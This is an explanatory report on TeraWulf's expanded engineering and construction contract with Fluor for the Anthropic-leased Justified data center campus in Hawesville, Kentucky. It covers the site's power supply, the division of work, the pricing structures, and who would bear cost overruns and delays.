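# The expanded TeraWulf–Fluor agreement to build the Anthropic data center in Hawesville, Kentucky

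## The companies, the site and the project

On 4 November 2026 the data center company TeraWulf and the engineering and construction company Fluor announced a contract for three data center buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky. Fluor is responsible for engineering, procurement and construction (EPC). TeraWulf calls the site the Justified Data Campus, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, has leased it for 20 years. Obando (2026), in *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus*, listed the contract's value as undisclosed and reported that early construction had already begun. Fluor had worked since March under a limited notice to proceed, which allows defined early work to start before the full contract is signed. The November agreement expands Fluor's work to the full project.

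On the same day, Google signed three credit support agreements, which commit it to meeting specified obligations of Anthropic under the leases if Anthropic does not.

Fluor's completion dates determine when TeraWulf starts to receive rent. Anthropic begins to pay rent on a data hall, a room or section of a building that holds computing equipment, only after TeraWulf has delivered it. Google's undertaking for a building takes effect once the last hall in that building reaches its commencement date, the day its lease starts. Until then, as Moadel (2026) pointed out in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction-period risk (the risk of delay, overspending or non-completion). TeraWulf expects to deliver the campus in phases from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. A delay to a building would also delay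 its rent and the Google support that TeraWulf is relying on to attract lenders.

### The companies and their roles

TeraWulf, of Easton, Maryland, began as a bitcoin miner, running large banks of computers that earn the cryptocurrency by performing calculations. That business depends above all on cheap and plentiful electricity. 凤凰网's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TeraWulf's own statements, describes the company's history. TeraWulf was founded in February 2021 and joined the Nasdaq stock exchange that December by merging with IKONICS. Paul Prager, the chief executive, had earlier founded Beowulf Energy, an energy infrastructure company. Nazar Khan, the chief technology officer, spent almost 20 years at Beowulf in charge of acquisitions and project development. TeraWulf's present business also requires finding and developing sites with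 good power supplies.

TeraWulf mainly builds data centers with power and cooling and leases them to companies that bring their own computers. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $76.2 million, of which $63 million, or about 83%, came from leases. Revenue from digital assets fell 69.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). In July, TeraWulf announced the sale of its 50.1% stake in a joint venture in Abernathy, Texas, to concentrate on campuses it owns outright.

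Justified is very large for a landlord of TeraWulf's size. The company's third-quarter lease revenue came from 102 megawatts (MW) of operating capacity, and the Kentucky campus would add about 401 MW. TeraWulf's market value was about $5.8 billion at the close on 4 November. Moadel put the development cost of the campus at $4 billion to $4.5 billion.

Fluor Corporation, of Irving, Texas, designs and builds large industrial projects. Its subsidiary Fluor Enterprises is the contracting company, although announcements and press reports mostly say just "Fluor". *Fluor targets energy over data centers* (Loria, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Fluor's chief executive, Jim Breuer, told investors that electricity projects suited the company better than the data centers they power. The TeraWulf contract followed three months later. The scale of the work, at least, is familiar to Fluor. According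 to *Fluor eyes 25 potential megaprojects with average value of $4.5B* (Obando, 2026), the company has its largest backlog of the decade (work under contract but not yet done) and is looking at 25 possible megaprojects with an average value of $4.5 billion. The whole Justified campus costs about that much, but Fluor's share of the cost is unpublished.

Anthropic is the only tenant and is expected to spend more on the campus than its landlord, TeraWulf. In an energy plan for Kentucky's Energy and Environment Cabinet, TeraWulf (2026) estimated that Fluor's buildings and the permanent site infrastructure would cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion. It expected Anthropic to install about $10 billion of computing equipment in the buildings.

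Google, though neither landlord nor tenant, supports Anthropic's promise to pay rent to make it more acceptable to lenders. This support ends if Anthropic obtains specified investment-grade credit ratings. Google made a similar arrangement with TeraWulf in August 2025, when it supported $1.8 billion of lease obligations owed by Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that rents space at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York State. In return, Google received warrants giving it the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares. 凤凰网 speculated that Google may hope to win orders for computing on its own AI chips.

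Two TeraWulf subsidiaries are also involved in the project. Raylan Data is the landlord and signed the lease with Anthropic. Justified DataPower is the electricity customer. It also said that it would own and operate the facility, according to *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), an 8 June order from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator.

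That claim does not fit easily with Raylan's role as landlord, since a landlord normally owns the property or leases it from the owner. Justified DataPower made the statement in a motion of 20 May, almost seven weeks before TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease, and the group may have rearranged its holdings since. Alternatively, Justified DataPower may own the land or the electrical plant while Raylan holds the buildings. Both subsidiaries signed the Google agreements alongside TeraWulf. Those agreements allow Google to take over Raylan's shares in some circumstances, which suggests that Raylan holds at least the leases. Developers often put a project's leases into a separate company so that lenders can take security over that company alone.

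### The smelter site

Hawesville is in Hancock County, on the Indiana border, about 75 miles southwest of Louisville. The site has more than 250 buildable acres, according to *TeraWulf-Anthropic Deal Paves Way for Kentucky Data Center Construction* (Funderburk, 2026). Century Aluminum ran a smelter there until 2022, and the area lost more than 600 jobs when it closed. *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (Niemeyer, 2026) reported that Century sold the idle plant after choosing Oklahoma for a new smelter. TeraWulf's purchase became public in February 2026, when *TeraWulf acquires sites in Kentucky, Maryland for data centre development* (Shih, 2026) described it as one of two acquisitions of brownfield sites, meaning land previously used by industry.

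The Hawesville site appeals to data center developers because of the power lines that served its smelter. A smelter makes aluminum by passing a very strong electric current through a molten bath day and night, so a utility has to build heavy transmission lines to serve it. An AI data center also draws a large and fairly steady load. According to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*, the high-voltage connection alone often takes several years on a new site, whereas Hawesville already had electrical connections and fiber-optic links. TeraWulf is reusing those lines and will pay for any upgrades they need.

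TeraWulf had to arrange its electricity supply separately from its grid connection. Its agreement is with Big Rivers, a cooperative that generates and transmits power, and Kenergy, the local cooperative that sells it to customers. Big Rivers will buy electricity for the campus on the regional wholesale market, rather than supply it from its own power plants, and pass on the exact cost. TeraWulf also pays more than $10 million a year for transmission and more than $16 million a year in surcharges. Big Rivers has reason to welcome the money because it has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed.

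Under the electricity agreement, in the most serious grid emergencies the utilities will cut power to the data center before they cut it to rural customers. The agreement has an initial term of 15 years with five-year extensions, while the Anthropic lease runs for 20 years, so the last years of the lease depend on an extension.

Residents voiced opposition at a July hearing in the county high school, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf’s Hancock County data center* (2026), a local public radio report. The regulator still approved the electricity agreement. TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 full-time construction jobs but only about 95 permanent employees of its own, far fewer than the smelter had. Anthropic will add some staff. TeraWulf also projects more than $22 million in local taxes in the first full year of operation, which depends on power prices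 and how the county values the property.

The main steps up to November 2026 were these:

- 16 March: Fluor (2026) announced the limited notice to proceed, which covered master planning and pre-construction services.
- 20 March: TeraWulf, Big Rivers and Kenergy entered into the electricity agreement.
- 6 July: TeraWulf announced the 20-year lease with Anthropic.
- 21 August: the Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the electricity agreement.
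- 4 November: TeraWulf and Fluor announced the EPC contract, and Google signed the three credit support agreements.

TeraWulf has a second Kentucky project, Muskie, which is easy to confuse with this one. Basu (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Rallies After Acquiring 1 GW 'Muskie' AI Data Campus In Kentucky* that TeraWulf acquired the planned one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) campus in May 2026. Muskie has a different utility, Kentucky Power. The first 500 MW should begin to arrive in 2028, and the second 500 MW requires new generating capacity. The Fluor contract of 4 November, the Anthropic lease and Google's agreements all concern Justified, the Hawesville project.

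### Grid power and critical IT load

Press reports give two sizes for the Hawesville campus, both correct because they measure different things. Construction Dive called it a 480-megawatt data center in March, while reports of the Anthropic lease in July put it at 401 MW.

The larger number is the power the site can draw from the grid, which is up to 480 MW in Fluor's March announcement and 482 MW in the electricity agreement. The smaller number is the critical IT load, the power available to the computing equipment. In a typical data center, cooling uses most of the difference. Lighting, other building uses, and losses in transformers and backup power systems account for some of the rest.

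On these figures the gap at Justified is 81 MW. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness, the total power a facility draws divided by the power that reaches its computers:

482 MW ÷ 401 MW ≈ 1.20

At the planned maximums, the connection leaves about a fifth of a watt for everything else per watt of computing. The campus's actual efficiency will depend on the cooling design, the weather and how heavily Anthropic uses its machines.

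TeraWulf's estimate of the critical IT load has risen. The company told the Kentucky attorney general during the electricity case, and repeated in the energy plan, that computing capacity would be about 370 MW, which would put the ratio at about 1.30. The lease with Anthropic is for roughly 31 MW more on the same grid connection. A more efficient cooling design or a smaller safety margin could account for the increase. The change matters to TeraWulf because critical IT load is the capacity it leases to Anthropic. The industry also uses this measure to compare building costs, and TeraWulf expects to spend about $10 million to $12 million per critical IT megawatt at Justified.

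### Buildings and data halls

The 401 MW are spread over three buildings, an average of about 134 MW each. Google signed a separate credit support agreement for each building. Each building contains several data halls with their own commencement dates, so TeraWulf can hand over one hall and start charging rent for it while Fluor is still working on the next.

At Lake Mariner, for example, the building TeraWulf calls CB4 has four data halls and 168 MW of capacity, an average of 42 MW per hall. On the earnings call in early November, Khan said that the tenant's equipment was in place and powered in the first two halls and that rent on them would start shortly. The other two were due to come online before the end of the year. At the same average size, Justified would have nine or ten halls, although TeraWulf may well divide the Kentucky buildings differently.

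## What Fluor has agreed to build

Press accounts of the EPC contract do not itemize Fluor's work on the three buildings. For details of how Fluor, TeraWulf, the utilities and Anthropic divide the work, this report therefore relies on TeraWulf's remarks to investors, its practice at Lake Mariner, and the usual terms of such contracts.

### What an EPC contract covers

Under an EPC contract, the owner deals with one company for the whole job. The contractor produces the detailed design, orders the equipment, supervises the building trades and hands over a working facility. On most large projects the electricians and pipefitters work for subcontractors, but the contractor is responsible to the owner for their work.

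Under a typical EPC contract, if a cooling pump at Hawesville turned out to be too small, TeraWulf would tell Fluor to fix it. Whether an engineer had specified the wrong pump or the supplier had shipped the wrong one, Fluor would have to resolve the problem with its own staff and suppliers.

A design-only contract would leave TeraWulf in a weaker position. The engineering firm would deliver drawings and specifications, and TeraWulf would hire the builders separately. TeraWulf would then have to establish who was at fault for the pump before anyone else paid for it. The engineers would normally owe compensation only if their work had fallen below professional standards.

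Construction management is closer to what Fluor is doing. In the simplest arrangement, a construction manager draws up the schedule and coordinates the trades for a fee, while the owner signs the contracts with the designer and the builders. Others hold the trade contracts themselves and guarantee a maximum price. Fluor's contract will also have a guaranteed maximum price, which the companies are still setting, according to Griffin. The main difference is that Fluor's contract includes the engineering, which a construction manager usually leaves to a designer hired by the owner.

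TeraWulf seems to have done more of the coordination itself at Lake Mariner. Khan said on the second-quarter earnings call that the company added a second electrical contractor there as the design became clearer, according to the investment site Statementdog's transcript, *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The workforce peaked at about 1,000 electricians. At Justified, Fluor should be mainly responsible for finding and managing the workforce. Prager said on the same call that Fluor was good at recruiting skilled people and committing them to a job by contract, and that TeraWulf's team knew Fluor from earlier power projects. Prager added that with a contractor like Fluor and the right region, TeraWulf might be able to exceed its target of leasing another 250 to 500 MW a year.

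TeraWulf is also involved in subcontracting. Khan described working with Fluor and other vendors to award work to subcontractors and keep labor prices within a range. That makes sense while the maximum price is not yet set, because it depends partly on the subcontractors' prices.

Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) says Fluor agreed to the "development and construction" of the three buildings. "Development" here most likely means engineering and preparation for construction. In the property business, developing a site includes buying the land, securing power, finding a tenant and raising the money, but TeraWulf has taken on all of those tasks.

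### The March notice

A full contract for a project of this size can take months to negotiate. A limited notice to proceed lets the contractor start on the design in the meantime, usually with a cap on what it may spend. If the project falls through, the owner pays for the work done so far and normally keeps the drawings.

The notice that Fluor (2026) announced in March allowed master planning, pre-construction services and early engineering to begin while the two companies finished the EPC documents. Master planning for a site like Hawesville, a former smelter, means deciding where to put the buildings, roads, electrical yards and cooling plant. Pre-construction services usually include cost estimates, a construction schedule, early talks with suppliers and a check that crews can build the design efficiently. Early engineering sets the main electrical and cooling layouts, which engineers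 need before they can size the largest equipment.

The notice was itself a paid contract. Fluor did not disclose the contract's value but said it would recognize its portion of that value in the first quarter of 2026. Construction Dive published an estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion for the whole project.

The notice let TeraWulf start early without committing to the buildings. When Fluor announced it, TeraWulf had no electricity agreement and no announced tenant. A full construction order then would have committed the company to billions of dollars of work with no rent to pay for it.

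TeraWulf's chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, later said that TeraWulf had put about $353 million of equity into Justified by 30 June, including $200 million for the site. The remaining $153 million or so is a rough ceiling on what TeraWulf had paid Fluor by then, since it covered all early development and Fluor's fees can only have been part of it. Fluor may also have done work that TeraWulf had not yet paid for.

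Fluor runs the project from its North American Data Center Execution Hub in Greenville, South Carolina. A lead office normally houses the engineers, buyers, schedulers and cost controllers, who issue the drawings and purchase orders, while a separate team supervises construction at the site. Fluor gave Greenville the lead on the whole project, so the office presumably kept that role when the full contract replaced the notice.

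### What "expanded" means

The November contract expanded Fluor's role from planning the campus to building it, but the campus itself did not grow. The March notice already covered a site with up to 480 MW of grid power, and the three buildings in the November contract will hold the 401 MW leased to Anthropic. Nothing in the coverage suggests that TeraWulf added a building between March and November.

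The new contract also added the full engineering, but Fluor had already done much of it. Khan said on the November call that the drawings were about 90% complete, far beyond what "early engineering" would normally mean. Fluor's remaining work was therefore mostly construction, along with any purchasing left to do.

It is also unclear what authorized the work between the two agreements. Obando says early construction began before the November announcement, and within days of the announcement TeraWulf told investors that crews were installing pilings, which are long columns set in the ground to carry a building's weight down to firmer soil or rock. Installing them is construction, which the March notice did not cover.

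The press coverage mentions only the March notice and the November contract. TeraWulf may have widened the notice during the summer or fall, signed an interim agreement with Fluor for the foundations, or hired a foundation contractor directly. The two companies may also have signed the definitive contract some time before they announced it. An interim agreement would be ordinary, since owners often extend a limited notice once or twice while the lawyers finish the main contract. The main contract then usually covers the earlier work too, so the contractor cannot later blame a fault in the building on foundations laid under different terms.

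The full contract was probably still unsigned in the summer. On the second-quarter call, an analyst asked whether TeraWulf had secured its construction contracts for the Anthropic project. Prager praised Fluor and said TeraWulf likes to fix its prices, but did not mention a signed construction contract.

Fluor is contracting through Fluor Enterprises, and TeraWulf may also be using a subsidiary, although the announcements name TeraWulf itself as the client. Project lenders usually want the borrower to hold the construction contract, or at least want the right to take over the contract, because otherwise they might be unable to finish the buildings if the developer failed.

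### Who does which part of the work

The table shows the most likely division of work at Justified. Only the first and last rows are based on direct statements about who does the work there.

| Work | Most likely responsible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the three buildings | Fluor | Announced contract |
| Site clearing and foundations | Fluor, perhaps with contractors hired by TeraWulf | Inferred from the contract and the early start |
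| Grid lines serving the site | Big Rivers and Kenergy, with TeraWulf paying for upgrades | Electricity agreement and usual practice |
| Substation on the campus | Open | No clear statement |
| Electrical distribution inside the buildings | Fluor | Usual in an EPC contract |
| Backup power | Fluor | Usual in an EPC contract |
| Main cooling plant and pipework | Fluor | Usual in an EPC contract |
| Cooling equipment close to the computers | Anthropic | Practice at Lake Mariner |
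| Testing | Fluor, with TeraWulf and Anthropic taking part | Usual practice and Lake Mariner |
| Computing equipment | Anthropic | TeraWulf's energy plan for Kentucky |

**Site preparation.** Old industrial sites often contain buried foundations and pipes, which crews have to remove before they can build. TeraWulf's second-quarter accounts include $3.3 million in site preparation and demolition costs for future projects, but the company did not say where it spent the money. If some of it went to Hawesville, TeraWulf was clearing ground there before Fluor had a full construction contract.

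**Electrical distribution.** Power reaches the campus at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear and further transformers distribute the power to the data halls. The parties normally define where the utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins, down to a particular set of terminals.

At Muskie, TeraWulf's other Kentucky project, Kentucky Power is expected to build a new 345-kilovolt substation. Hawesville already has the smelter's connection, but it is unclear how much of the old substation TeraWulf can keep or who will build any replacement. The substation matters to Fluor because it cannot properly test a finished building until enough power reaches it. Fluor would normally have a good claim to more time if the utility or another contractor finished the substation late, but not if the substation were part of its own work.

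**Backup power.** In a conventional data center, batteries carry the load for the first seconds or minutes of a power cut while generators start. Both are normally part of the building, so the EPC contractor is responsible for them. The accounts of Fluor's contract do not describe the backup system, and its size will depend on what TeraWulf promised Anthropic. Some AI data center operators put batteries in the computer racks, which would move part of this work to the tenant. Others accept less backup for computing jobs they can interrupt and restart.

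At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf provides the building's cooling, while the tenant installs and adjusts its own cooling distribution equipment. In a liquid-cooled data center, such equipment typically transfers heat from the liquid circulating through the computers to the building's water loop. If Justified follows the same pattern, Fluor's responsibility would end roughly where the building's pipes meet Anthropic's equipment. If a chip then overheated, Fluor and Anthropic would need measurements at that connection to tell whether Fluor's pipes had delivered too little water or Anthropic had set up its equipment badly.

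**Testing.** The data center industry calls the testing of a new building commissioning. According to Statementdog's transcript, Khan divided the process at Lake Mariner into six levels:

- Level 0 is design and planning.
- Level 1 consists of tests on major equipment at the factory, before the manufacturer ships it.
- At Level 2, the project team checks that crews have installed and connected the equipment correctly. The tenant starts to install its cooling distribution equipment.
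- At Level 3, the team switches on individual systems and tests them under operating conditions. The tenant starts to bring in server racks.
- Level 4 tests how well the systems perform. Passing it is the contractual delivery milestone at Lake Mariner.
- Khan did not describe Level 5. In common industry usage it tests all the systems together, often by cutting the power on purpose.

The contractor's crews and the tenant's staff therefore work in the same data hall from Level 2 onward, and either could be at fault for a failed test. Fluor's role in commissioning at Justified could range from running the tests to assisting a specialist hired by TeraWulf. Fluor has the lighter role in its contract with the nuclear fuel company Centrus for a uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. The American Nuclear Society reported that Fluor would lead engineering, manage procurement and oversee construction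 there, but would only "support" commissioning.

**Handover.** Fluor hands each data hall over to TeraWulf, which then hands it over to Anthropic. TeraWulf has a strong interest in using the same test for both handovers. Otherwise, Fluor could finish a hall under the construction contract while Anthropic still had grounds to refuse it under the lease. It is unclear whether the two contracts use the same test.

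### Equipment that TeraWulf buys

Procurement is part of an EPC contractor's job, but TeraWulf may have bought much of the most important equipment itself. Khan told investors that TeraWulf keeps 12-month rolling forecasts with its own vendors. By the time it signs a lease, it has usually paid deposits and settled equipment prices, or is about to. TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease in July, four months before the Fluor contract.

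In November, Khan said that the project was more than 80% complete on long-lead equipment and would reach 100% by the end of the year. Such equipment, which includes large transformers, switchgear and generators, can take a year or more to arrive. The percentage probably refers to orders, not deliveries, since crews had only recently started on the foundations. Griffin's account of the call does not identify the buyer.

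Owners often buy such equipment early and have the contractor install it. This saves time, but it can mean that the contractor is no longer solely responsible for the project, which is what makes an EPC contract attractive. For example, if TeraWulf orders a transformer for Fluor to install and the manufacturer delivers it two months late, the delay comes from TeraWulf's side of the project. Fluor would normally get more time and might also be able to charge for crews left waiting. Fluor pays if its own crew drops the transformer while unloading it.

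Responsibility is harder to settle when the transformer arrives on time and passes inspection but fails when the crew first switches it on. The manufacturer may blame the installation, while Fluor blames the manufacturer. TeraWulf has a contract with each, so it has to work out which is right. The Level 1 factory test and the arrival inspection are then important evidence, because they help show whether the fault was there before Fluor handled the transformer.

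TeraWulf could close most of this gap by transferring its purchase orders to Fluor. Fluor would then deal with the manufacturer and be responsible for a late or faulty transformer, as it would under an ordinary EPC contract. Contractors usually ask for something in return for taking responsibility for suppliers they did not choose, such as a higher price or a chance to review the orders first. Fluor may also have placed some of the orders for TeraWulf before November. Its responsibility for those orders would depend on whether it acted as TeraWulf's agent or bought in its own name.

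Fluor's design work makes it difficult for the company to disclaim all responsibility, even for equipment that TeraWulf bought. Fluor's engineers have to connect the transformer to the switchgear, protect it from faults and keep it cool. If the transformer meets its specification but does not work properly with the equipment around it, the mistake is probably in the engineering. An EPC contractor is normally responsible for engineering mistakes unless the contract lets it rely on information supplied by the owner.

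Centrus is in a comparable position in Ohio. Fluor is managing the procurement of key materials and services for the company's plant there, but Centrus's chief executive, Amir Vexler, said that manufacturing of the centrifuges, the plant's central machines, was already underway when the company announced Fluor's appointment. A contract can therefore make Fluor responsible for "procurement" without Fluor having bought everything that goes into the building.

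### Changes requested by the tenant

Fluor has agreed to build a particular design, but the design may change. At CB3, an earlier building at Lake Mariner, the tenant, Fluidstack, asked for about 43 changes, according to Fleury. Each affected the cost and the schedule. Fluidstack was still adjusting its electrical and cooling requirements during design, purchasing and construction, partly to suit the latest computing hardware.

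Anthropic could do the same at Justified. In an EPC contract, the owner normally has to issue a change order for work outside the agreed design, and the contractor can ask for more money and time. Anthropic's requests would go to TeraWulf under the lease, and TeraWulf would pass them on to Fluor as change orders. TeraWulf now has a reference design from Lake Mariner, which should reduce surprises, and it deals with Anthropic directly rather than through an intermediary such as Fluidstack. But the drawings are nearly finished and most of the long-lead equipment is apparently on order, so even a modest change to the cooling could mean redrawing plans and replacing equipment already in production.

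## What the contract costs and who bears overruns and delay

Fluor and TeraWulf have not disclosed the value of the construction contract. The roughly $4 billion in many headlines is the cost of the whole project, which TeraWulf pays. Anthropic pays for its computers, which should cost about $10 billion more. The $19 billion in Moadel's headline is roughly what Anthropic has committed to pay under its leases over the initial 20 years.

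The contract value and the project cost are the easiest figures to confuse. Seattle DJC accurately reported in its headline that Fluor would build a $4 billion campus, but a reader could easily misread this as TeraWulf paying Fluor $4 billion.

Fluor's contract is almost certainly worth less than the project's total cost, because TeraWulf also has to pay its own staff, lawyers and lenders, and it spent $200 million on the site. The largest uncertainty is whether the contract includes the electrical and cooling equipment, which makes up a large part of the cost of a data center. Fluor's contract could be more than $1 billion below the project cost if TeraWulf keeps any equipment orders it placed directly, but the gap will be much smaller if Fluor takes them over.

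### How the project estimate grew

The estimate Construction Dive published in March came from Cleanview, a platform that tracks data centers. Fluor had just started on the master plan, so any estimate then was rough. In July, Funderburk cited an estimate of around $4 billion from Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm. TeraWulf made two estimates of its own, one in its energy plan for Kentucky and a higher one that Moadel reported in November.

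| Estimate | Amount | Made by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $3–4 billion | Cleanview, in Construction Dive | TeraWulf's investment in converting the smelter site |
| Energy plan, 2026 | $3.5–4 billion | TeraWulf | Fluor's buildings and permanent site infrastructure |
| July 2026 | About $4 billion | Industrial Info Resources, in Funderburk | TeraWulf's spending on the conversion |
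| November 2026 | $4–4.5 billion | TeraWulf, in Moadel | Development of the campus |

Between March and November, the low end of the estimated cost range rose by $1 billion and the high end by $500 million. The March range came from an outside tracker, so these increases do not reliably measure how the campus's cost changed. TeraWulf's own two estimates make a better comparison, but the planned critical IT load rose from about 370 MW to about 401 MW between them.

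For the November estimate, the cost per megawatt of critical IT load is:

$4.0 billion ÷ 401 MW ≈ $10.0 million per MW

$4.5 billion ÷ 401 MW ≈ $11.2 million per MW

The same calculation for the energy plan gives about $9.5 million to $10.8 million per megawatt. The midpoint of TeraWulf's estimate rose by about 13%, but the cost per megawatt rose by only about 5%, so most of the increase came from the extra capacity. The rest may reflect higher prices, or the November figure may include more items. The energy plan's figure covered only buildings and site infrastructure, whereas "development cost" often also includes land and interest during construction.

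At the top of TeraWulf's own range of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, the campus would cost about $4.8 billion, some $300 million more than the highest November figure.

Dividing the November estimate by the 482 MW grid connection instead would give $8.3 million to $9.3 million per megawatt and make Justified look cheaper than it is.

### Three ways to price construction

Under a fixed-price contract, also called a lump-sum contract, the contractor does a defined job for a set amount. The contractor keeps the difference if the work costs less and pays it if the work costs more. A careful contractor therefore adds a contingency to the price, which the owner pays even if nothing goes wrong.

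A cost-reimbursable contract puts most of the risk on the owner, who pays the contractor's actual costs plus a fee. The owner can usually inspect the contractor's accounts and refuse costs the contract does not allow. The contractor has less reason to save money, although some contracts tie part of the fee to meeting a target cost.

Under a cost-reimbursable contract with a guaranteed maximum price, the owner pays actual costs and the fee up to that maximum, and the contractor pays anything above it. If the job costs less than the maximum, the owner keeps the savings or shares them with the contractor.

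Griffin reported this form for Justified, with the amount still to be set. Fluor's fee and the treatment of any savings are not public.

A maximum price looks like a compromise between what the two companies usually want. TeraWulf prefers fixed prices, while Fluor has been moving away from them. On its August earnings call, Fluor (2026) told investors that its new second-quarter awards were overwhelmingly reimbursable. Jim Breuer, Fluor's chief executive, did not rule out fixed prices, but he said when discussing gas power plants that Fluor would not convert a project to a lump sum until it could understand and price the risk.

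Fluor should now be able to do that for much of Justified. The drawings are nearly complete, so Fluor can count most of the cable, pipe and concrete instead of estimating the amounts. Labor is harder to predict because the project needs hundreds of electricians and pipefitters in a rural county.

Until the companies agree on the maximum, TeraWulf is probably reimbursing Fluor's costs without an overall ceiling. Waiting to agree may also weaken TeraWulf's bargaining position, because crews are already on the site and replacing Fluor would cause months of delay that TeraWulf can hardly afford. But a ceiling set now should need a smaller contingency than one set in March, when there was hardly a design to price.

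### Who would pay for a 10% overrun

If slower work than expected and higher material prices pushed the project 10% over its budget of $4 billion to $4.5 billion, the overrun would be $400 million to $450 million. The example below assumes that Fluor's contract covers the whole project cost. Fluor's real exposure would be smaller, since TeraWulf has already bought the land and pays some other costs directly.

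| Pricing | TeraWulf pays | Fluor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price equal to the budget | Nothing extra | $400–450 million |
| Cost-reimbursable | $400–450 million | Nothing, though it might lose part of its fee |
| Maximum price equal to the budget | Nothing extra | $400–450 million |
| Maximum price 5% above the budget | $200–225 million | $200–225 million |
| Maximum price 10% above the budget | $400–450 million | Nothing |

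A guaranteed maximum could therefore protect TeraWulf from all of an overrun or none of it, depending on the amount, which the companies have yet to settle. A high maximum would be easy for Fluor to accept but would do little for TeraWulf or its lenders.

An overrun of this size would be serious for either company. It would equal about 7% to 8% of TeraWulf's market value in early November. Fluor is larger, but its construction margins are thin. It expected a 2026 margin of 2.5% to 3% in Urban Solutions, the division that includes the TeraWulf work. On an illustrative $4 billion contract, that would be a profit of $100 million to $120 million. A $400 million overrun would be more than three times that profit. It would also equal most of the $500 million to $525 million in adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization that Fluor expected for the whole company in 2026.

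Fluor has recently had losses of this kind on the Gordie Howe International Bridge, between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, including $44 million in the second quarter. Fluor blamed the second-quarter loss on exchange rates, a subcontractor's bankruptcy and changes made by the client. Without that loss, Urban Solutions' profit for the quarter would have been more than double the $38 million it earned.

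TeraWulf also has to consider which Fluor company would pay, because its contract is with a subsidiary, Fluor Enterprises. TeraWulf would normally ask the parent, Fluor Corporation, to guarantee the contract, and a lender would probably insist on a guarantee. It is not known whether the parent has given one. Fluor Corporation had $3 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to absorb even the largest overrun in the table.

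### Damages for late completion

A maximum price does not compensate TeraWulf if the building is late. Construction contracts usually handle delay through liquidated damages, most often a fixed amount for each day the contractor finishes late. The parties agree on the rate when they sign, so the owner does not have to prove its loss afterward. American courts generally enforce the rate if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if it amounts to a penalty.

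Anthropic's rent is worth roughly $2.6 million a day for the whole campus, or about $870,000 for an average building, if the $19 billion is spread evenly over 20 years at $950 million a year. First-year rent may well be lower, since long leases often include annual increases. If the 20 years run from the day the lease starts, a late start may postpone the rent rather than cancel it. TeraWulf would still have to pay interest in the meantime, and the lease may require it to compensate Anthropic for the delay.

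Contractors rarely accept unlimited damages, so a contract typically caps damages for delay at a percentage of the contract price, and the contractor's total liability at a higher amount. Suppose Fluor's contract were worth $3 billion and capped delay damages at 10%, and Fluor owed the full $2.6 million a day. Fluor would reach the $300 million cap after about 115 days of delay to the whole campus, and would owe TeraWulf no damages for any further delay.

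Many contracts also exclude claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. Liquidated damages are then often the owner's only way to recover lost rent, and if the daily rate is low, the owner bears most of the loss. These limits usually don't apply to fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and often don't apply to the cost of finishing the building. The second exception is important under a maximum price, because if Fluor's liability cap covered overruns as well as damages, TeraWulf could have to pay part of a large overrun above that price.

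Anthropic's rent starts separately for each data hall, so TeraWulf would do best with separate delay damages for each one. A single deadline for the campus would give Fluor no financial reason to hurry with the first hall. A deadline for each building would work better but could still leave TeraWulf without compensation if one hall was late and the building was on time.

It is not known whether Fluor's contract includes liquidated damages, at what rate, or what limits apply to its liability.

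### When the price and deadline can change

Change orders can raise even a fixed or maximum price. TeraWulf would pay for the extra work under any of the pricing methods, and Fluor would not owe damages for the days that work adds. If changes requested by TeraWulf or Anthropic caused half of the 10% overrun, TeraWulf would have to pay that half even under a fixed price.

For this reason, much of the argument on a large project is about what counts as a change. If Anthropic asks for more cooling in one hall, for example, Fluor may regard that as new work, while TeraWulf may say the original specification already required it. Owners can usually order the contractor to carry on while the two sides argue about the price, so the contractor has to pay for the work first and try to recover the money later. At the Gordie Howe bridge, Fluor was still settling commercial matters with the client after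 the bridge opened to traffic.

Fluor will hand over Justified in stages, as it is doing with a mining project. In August, Breuer said Fluor had delivered some early portions of the mine project but was still negotiating additional work with the client. Any agreement would probably change the schedule. At Justified, a late change to one building could similarly leave Fluor and TeraWulf arguing over its deadline while Anthropic was already paying rent on another.

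### Fluor's backlog and its interest in data centers

A TeraWulf contract of $3 billion to $4 billion would be a major award even for Fluor. It would add about 11% to 15% to the company's backlog, which was $26.9 billion at the end of June. Fluor won $6.1 billion of new awards in the second quarter, which Loria reported was $1.8 billion more than a year earlier.

Fluor booked the early work in the first quarter. In its results for that quarter, Fluor (2026) listed data centers among the markets where it had recently won awards. It is less clear when Fluor booked the full contract. In August, Fluor was still negotiating the commercial terms, and Breuer included a big data center prospect among the awards that might come in the third or fourth quarter. Obando reported record new awards for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. On the 6 November call, Breuer listed data center work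 among the types of project in Fluor's growing backlog.

That remark is consistent with Fluor booking the contract in either quarter. The contract may have contributed to the record if the companies signed it before the end of September, but it belongs in the fourth quarter if they signed it shortly before the announcement on 4 November. Fluor may also have had to book an estimate, or only part of the work, because the maximum price was not final.

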